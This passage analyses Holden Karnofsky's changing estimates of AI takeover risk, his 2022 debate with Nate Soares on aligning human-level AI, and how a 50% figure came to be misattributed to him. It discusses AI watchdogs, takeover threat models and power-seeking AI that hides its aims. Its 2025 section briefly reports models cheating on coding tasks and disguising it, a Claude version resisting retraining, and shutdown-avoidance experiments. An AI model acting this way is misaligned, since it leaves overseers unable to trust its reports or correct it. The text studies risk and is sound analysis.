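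He first argued that pessimists needed very strong arguments to treat takeover as certain, because it is a fairly specific event and the minimal-dignity conditions leave most of the future open. This is a reasonable case against certainty, but it is equally consistent with only a 1% chance of avoiding takeover. To justify a chance above 10%, he needed to describe ways that things could go well.

The most important possibility was that AI of roughly human ability would be easy to align. At the time, developers trained the best models mostly by having them predict huge amounts of text, then used a little reinforcement learning. Karnofsky thought the text might teach a model what people normally mean by their requests. A little careful reinforcement might then be enough to make it do what they meant, with few opportunities to reward deception by accident. He guessed that developers would rely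 more on rewarding results over time, which he considered more dangerous. They did, most visibly with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, so this reason for hope is weaker than it was in 2023.

He also described precautions that might work without any breakthrough. Developers could train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other systems were dangerous, search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour, or train models using measurements of their internal states. Companies might do some of this just to avoid lawsuits. If these precautions worked, aligned systems might greatly outnumber misaligned ones. The aligned systems could then help researchers find a cheap method of aligning stronger AI, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments imposed strict controls. The aligned systems might also fix so many security holes that people could contain even very capable AI.

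Karnofsky listed three common objections:

- AI might quickly become so much more powerful than its supervisors that they never get to use safe, human-level systems.
- AI might be unable to reach even human-level ability without acquiring dangerous ambitions.
- Attack might be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems could cause a catastrophe despite being heavily outnumbered.

He found all three plausible but thought each less than 50% likely. He did expect progress to be explosive by historical standards, with perhaps only months between human-level AI and something far more capable. But he thought human-level systems might do a lot of useful work in those months.

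He expected society's handling of AI to look like "a dumpster fire", with flawed safety measures and reckless people even at the best companies. But he thought most successful projects, including the eradication of smallpox, looked like that up close. Flawed measures may still work, as a bed net full of holes may still prevent malaria.

Karnofsky called it a strong bet that aligned AI would be better than misaligned AI, but put his confidence at no more than 95%, because he did not know what people would do with obedient AI or what misaligned AI would do with the world. His odds of a takeover by misaligned AI are therefore not quite the same as odds of a bad future.

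### The disagreement with Nate Soares

Nate Soares, who led MIRI, had challenged the hope that human-level AI might be easy to align. He and Karnofsky argued about it on Slack in late 2022. Karnofsky later published a summary, which Soares reviewed, as *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*.

They discussed a deliberately simple plan. Developers would build a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and assume it had the raw ability to do excellent alignment research. They would then use about ten rounds of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly like a particular researcher, called Alice in the summary. Karnofsky thought this unusually safe, since Alice would not do anything monstrous and developers would have few chances to reward deception. He would consider it a real possibility that humanity would simply get lucky if the plan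 had at least a 20% chance of producing safe, powerful AI, but would think people needed major advances if the chance was 10% or less.

Soares thought the plan would very probably fail. A model can predict Alice's routine work from shallow patterns, but not how she handles a new problem. To predict that, it must learn that she gets unstuck by reconsidering her goals, looking for resources and removing obstacles. Those habits help with almost any goal. Alice's decency is harder to learn, because a selfish but prudent person would do many of the same good things. Even someone who secretly wanted to conquer the world, for example, would not murder strangers for their money. As the model moved further from its training data, Soares expected it to keep more of its skill at pursuing goals than of its restraint.

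Soares was about 85% confident of this. He said his confidence came from repeatedly imagining ways a model might go wrong and how its training might have prevented them. Karnofsky replied that useful research might need much less of this reflection, and that a model might easily learn not to do obviously terrible things. He had discussed related ideas with machine learning researchers, including Paul Christiano, and believed they understood Soares's intuition and rejected it, though he was very unsure of that.

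Karnofsky could imagine becoming about 70% confident that Soares was right if he thought about the question in much more detail. This is a hypothetical level of confidence in one technical claim, not a chance of doom. Soares made a similar point about his own 85%, saying his near-certainty of doom came from "doom being disjunctive", meaning that there were many separate ways to fail. He wrote elsewhere that success seemed to require clearing technical, sociopolitical and moral hurdles.

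Karnofsky argued that each of the three common objections was less than 50% likely. A serious problem with this argument is that rejecting each objection separately does not make the total risk low. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 40% chance of being right and that they are independent. The chance that all three are wrong is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so there is a 78% chance that at least one is right. Karnofsky could answer that humanity might survive even if one of them were right, and 22% is still above his 10%.

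In a later review posted with the *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, the reviewer found neither side's case decisive but was more worried by Karnofsky's. The reviewer argued that an accurate imitation of a person might abuse great power, as many people would, while a poor imitation might be useless for research. The reviewer doubted that any level of accuracy in between would be both safe and useful.

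Karnofsky found Soares's argument more reasonable than MIRI's earlier ones, but he wrote "I'm not sure my actual p(doom) changed at all", because he had expected to eventually see an argument about this strong. He proposed that Soares should become more optimistic if AI systems made serious contributions to alignment research while still being bad at some basic reasoning. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AI systems were often the lead authors of interesting papers in other sciences but produced nothing comparable on alignment. Soares was less hopeful that the evidence would be clear, because he already thought that much of the alignment research other people admired was hopeless.

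## His statements from mid-2023 to 2025

In 2023 Karnofsky narrowed his work to the transition to advanced AI. In an interview published on 31 July, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he discussed what an AI takeover would mean for people.

### Takeover and extinction

Karnofsky thought it "really unclear" whether everyone would die even if huge numbers of AI systems with their own values joined forces and took over. He reasoned that AI systems expanding through the galaxy could leave people a pleasant life on Earth while giving up very little, so even a weak reason to spare humanity might be enough. For instance, the systems might suspect that someone was simulating them to see how they treated people. He had tried and failed to understand why MIRI was sure that everyone would die.

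He disagreed even more strongly with the idea that people would be safe once AI was aligned. Misalignment was "the number one thing" for him, but he said he would still work on AI full time if he knew AI systems would do exactly what people wanted. He said a head of state with terrible values might gain enormous power. People might also mistreat digital minds, or create minds that hold fixed beliefs and reshape the world to suit them.

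His odds of takeover therefore differ from both odds of extinction and a p(doom). If takeover had a 40% chance and killed everyone in half the cases, the chance of extinction by this route would be 20%. The 40% would also exclude catastrophes without a takeover, such as a permanent dictatorship supported by obedient AI.

He also explained why he had some hope. If AGI were 100 years away, he thought there would be "a good chance" that human researchers could make it safe. A large workforce of roughly human-level AI systems might do thousands of years of such research in a few months. He disliked the idea of leaving the problem to systems that nobody yet trusted, but he said "it could work."

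### "So: above 10%"

On 27 October 2023 Karnofsky published *We're not ready*, a post about whether AI development should pause. He put the chance of "a world run by misaligned AI", or something much like it, at "between 10-90% (so: above 10%)". The estimate assumed that sufficiently advanced AI arrived "relatively soon on something like today's trajectory". He gave no date by which the takeover would happen.

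The numbers match his range from August 2022, but the earlier statement was less direct. In 2022 he said only which estimates he had little sympathy for, and only within the Magma scenario. In 2023 he dropped that scenario and gave the range as his own estimate. His words in brackets show that his main point was that the risk exceeded 10%, though he still ruled out near-certainty by capping the range at 90%.

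In the same post he put the chance of transformative AI "within a few years" at more than 10%. In 2021 he had given the same figure for the 15 years to 2036. If "relatively soon" covers the next few years, multiplying the two lower limits gives a chance of more than 1% (0.1 × 0.1) that transformative AI would be built in that time and lead to a world run by misaligned AI. He didn't think the world could prepare adequately in a few years, because better information security might take years to build and alignment needed breakthroughs that nobody could schedule. He thought even decades of hard work might not be enough.

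Karnofsky wrote, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now." If everyone shared his views, governments would halt work on more capable general AI, on the hardware for training it and on algorithms that would speed it up. Developers would resume only when they knew how to go somewhat further at negligible risk of catastrophe, and this cycle of pauses and small steps might last for decades. One commenter objected that a hardware pause of more than ten years would effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia. Karnofsky was willing to accept such consequences, which shows that he took the danger very seriously. But his estimate can't be inferred from this, because even a 10% chance of losing control of the world might justify them.

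He was less sure about partial pauses, because cautious developers might stop while reckless ones raced ahead, or progress might jump when a weak ban ended. He favoured responsible scaling policies, in which companies agree in advance on conditions that would make them pause, as a compromise that people with very different estimates could support. He thought these policies would not be enough without regulation. He was looking for measures that did not depend on agreement about the odds, so he had little need for a more exact figure.

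### Where the 50% came from

In March 2026 Wikipedia's article *P(doom)* listed Karnofsky at 50%. It cited Thomas's *Are we ready for P(doom)?*, a March 2024 article in the British magazine *The Spectator*. Thomas wrote that he got his numbers from the website of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. He wrongly described Open Philanthropy as an AI research company.

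PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* includes Karnofsky, with a general warning that people define the term differently and often leave out the time horizon. PauseAI may have taken his number from Scott Alexander's March 2023 list on Astral Codex Ten, where Alexander noted that it answered only a somewhat related question. Five of the figures in *The Spectator* match Alexander's:

- 50% for Karnofsky
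- 35% for the forecaster Eli Lifland
- 33% for Alexander himself
- 30% for AI safety researchers
- 10–20% for Paul Christiano

The match is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that PauseAI copied the number.

None of these lists quotes Karnofsky as giving a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe. Someone might have averaged his range, since 50% is the midpoint of 10% and 90%, but Alexander's note suggests that the number was an answer to a different question. There is no good reason to treat it as his p(doom). Later in 2026, Wikipedia's editors replaced it with 10–90%, citing the August 2022 post. Karnofsky gave that range for AI takeover in the Magma scenario, a condition the table states only in a note.

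### "Probably a happy ending"

Karnofsky was working at Anthropic when Wiblin interviewed him again on 25 and 28 July 2025. His wife co-founded the company and is its president, and he said listeners should take his large financial stake into account when judging his views.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky rated humanity's handling of AI "pretty close to a 0" out of 10. He still guessed that "we'll probably get a happy ending" even if people do "a horrible job", but stressed that this was subjective. He also said people were taking far more risk with AI than in any other area, and far more than they should.

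Karnofsky had just been arguing with Wiblin about whether careful companies can make much difference. Wiblin suggested that the least careful company might decide the outcome, because other companies' precautions might not help much if one reckless developer builds a rogue AI that nobody can stop, or sells a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon.

Karnofsky replied that the side with more resources usually wins. For example, criminals ignore rules that bind the police, yet many countries have fairly good rule of law. He imagined that the three leading AI companies took some precautions, a group behind them took fewer, and a few irresponsible developers took none. The leaders' AI systems would run most of the economy and could detect and sabotage the dangerous ones. Even if a reckless developer later used AI to improve AI very rapidly, it would start behind and have fewer resources.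 If most AI resources were on the good side, he thought the chance of a happy ending should be "more than 50/50".

That figure depends on careful developers staying ahead, and Karnofsky said the world would have a problem if they didn't. Suppose there is a 60% chance that most AI resources end up in safer hands, and that a happy ending has a 70% chance if they do and a 20% chance if they don't. The overall chance of a happy ending is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 50%.

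The comparison with the police is reasonable but has limits. Wiblin pointed out that biological weapons may favour the attacker, and that countries may rush to give AI control of military forces for fear of falling behind. Karnofsky agreed that recklessness could sometimes be an advantage, but he knew of few cases in which a small destructive group had defeated a much better-resourced majority. People have never shared the world with machines that could match them, though, so history may not be a good guide.

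80,000 Hours wrote in its summary of the episode that Karnofsky put "roughly 50/50 odds" on things going well even if humanity remains reckless. This is less optimistic than his "probably", and it lacks the condition attached to his "more than 50/50". He did come close to even odds just before he predicted a happy ending, when he said he didn't know whether a happy or a sad ending was the easier story to tell overall. He may have been undecided between even odds and something a little better.

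Karnofsky also said in the interview that some people in AI might accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history. The number is easy to misattribute to him, but he immediately added that he didn't feel that way.

### People who use AI to seize power

Wiblin asked how a good outcome could be likely when so many separate things could go wrong. Karnofsky replied that the dangers were connected, because AI systems safe enough to do useful research could help with all of them. He compared AI to the industrial revolution, which brought many dangers and much suffering but did not end civilisation.

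One danger was that somebody would use AI to take over the world forever. Karnofsky called this a serious risk that had received too little attention compared with misalignment. He said, "But is that a 50% risk? No, I think it's not," which gives an upper limit but no specific estimate.

He reasoned that few people would ever be in a position to take over, and that even the average head of state who could do it would probably want a prosperous world where people mostly did as they liked. A weakness in this argument is that people who seize permanent power are unlikely to be average. In 2023 Karnofsky had warned against assuming that a leader with terrible values would become kinder after gaining great power.

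### Misaligned and power-seeking AI

Karnofsky's optimism also relied on a distinction between AI that is merely misaligned and AI that is both misaligned and power-seeking, a phrase he took from Carlsmith's report. A misaligned AI might care more about fun and less about health than its developers intended. A misaligned and power-seeking AI would try to gain control over people, perhaps by scheming to take over the world. Karnofsky compared merely misaligned AI to people, who have plenty of bad desires but still do useful work and mostly follow the rules.

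Karnofsky thought that the AI systems of 2025 were clearly misaligned. Elon Musk's company had tried to make its chatbot Grok less "woke", and Grok began calling itself MechaHitler. Other models cheated on programming tasks and disguised the result, or helped with harmful requests after users tricked them. But he saw few signs that models wanted power. Researchers had looked for ambitious behaviour, and he thought the closest they had come to finding it was a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, that resisted attempts to make it stop caring about animals. He knew of experiments in which models did extreme things to avoid shutdown, but thought it was unclear what the results meant.

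The distinction affects the odds because a takeover requires more than misalignment. In an invented example, if every advanced AI is misaligned but only 40% of possible training methods produce one that seeks power, and such an AI succeeds half the time, the chance of takeover is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. Someone can therefore be sure that alignment will be imperfect and still expect people to remain in control.

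Karnofsky contrasted his view with a "logistic success curve", a view he associated with Yudkowsky. On that view, safety work achieves almost nothing until it passes a critical threshold, after which the chance of success rises sharply. Karnofsky thought this made sense only if an AI would inevitably pursue some goal ruthlessly, so that anything short of the right goal would kill everyone. He had tried hard to understand this view and failed. He expected roughly human-level AI to have a messier mixture of desires, possibly including a strong wish to be honest. He was much less sure about AI that far exceeded human abilities.

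### "Less Dignity, More Hope"

About six months before the interview, Karnofsky circulated an unpublished memo called "Less Dignity, More Hope". The title recalls his 2023 argument that humanity might succeed even if it handled AI badly. In it, he explained why society's response had disappointed him but the technical news had made him more hopeful.

In 2023 Karnofsky saw signs that the world was taking the danger seriously. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton spoke out, they and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement on extinction risk, and Britain hosted an international summit. By 2025 he had seen even moderate proposals for regulation meet fierce hostility and fail. Some American politicians had tried to block state regulation of AI without introducing federal rules to replace it. Companies had also behaved recklessly with little consequence, as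 in the Grok episode.

His greatest source of hope was that AI had not passed quickly through the human level. In a talk, Bostrom had shown a chart that placed a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, suggesting that AI would pass both at nearly the same time. Karnofsky called the chart "just falsified". He thought it was hard to deny that AI had passed the village idiot's level with GPT-4 in 2023, and by his count researchers had since had two and a half years to study models that were capable enough to be informative but too weak to take over. Wiblin noted, however, that progress could still accelerate sharply.

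The way companies trained their models also encouraged Karnofsky. He had expected them to tell an AI to make money by any means, give it a long time, and reward it for the result. An AI trained like that might learn that deceiving people and accumulating resources works. Instead, companies were getting further than he had expected with short, narrow tasks, especially in programming and AI research. Such tasks might teach a model to fake success, but they gave it little practice at gaining power.

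He compared this with evolution, which rewards people for what they achieve over a lifetime. Somebody can spend 30 years becoming powerful and then use that power to have and support children. He said this had made humans fairly, but not completely, power-seeking. A model trained on programming tasks seemed to him more like a career software engineer, who may have learned office politics and some cheating but probably not a desire to rule the world.

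In 2023 Karnofsky feared that AI would arrive before people were ready for it. In 2025 he still worried about speed, but thought an earlier arrival might make power-seeking less likely, because companies would have had less time to move to long, open-ended tasks.

Karnofsky was not confident about any of this. He believed there was a high chance that companies would eventually train AI in ways that produced power-seeking, so his hope depended largely on how much safety research AI systems could do first. He still thought good behaviour was weak evidence of safety, since an AI that wanted power might behave well until it had a chance to take it. He doubted that the models of 2025 were doing this, because they were too unreliable to keep it up, though that reason for doubt weakens as models become more reliable.

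### Comparing 2023 with 2025

Karnofsky's 2023 estimate and his 2025 guess are compatible. In 2023 he put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI above 10%. In 2025 he guessed that a happy ending was more likely than not, which implies a chance of takeover below 50% if he counts any such takeover as an unhappy ending. An unchanged estimate of 30%, for example, would fit both statements.

| Hypothetical chance of AI takeover | 2023 | 2025 | Fits both statements? |
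|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| Large fall | 80% | 40% | Yes |
| Rise | 15% | 40% | Yes |

Neither figure proves that his estimate changed, let alone in which direction. An estimate could rise or fall a lot and still be "above 10%".

Judging by his comments on his own thinking, Karnofsky seems to have become somewhat more hopeful, but he gave no figures for his view before and after the change. Wiblin described the memo as suggesting that a good outcome might have become more likely, and Karnofsky did not object. He called the technical developments good news, though "not amazing news". He also said that he had once worried too much about how companies would use reinforcement learning.

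Although he had become more hopeful, he still thought that the world should ideally develop AI much more slowly, and that the risk could not become low unless governments played an important role. Unlike some other advocates of slowing down, he thought it would achieve little for one company to drop out, because many of its competitors would be glad if it did.
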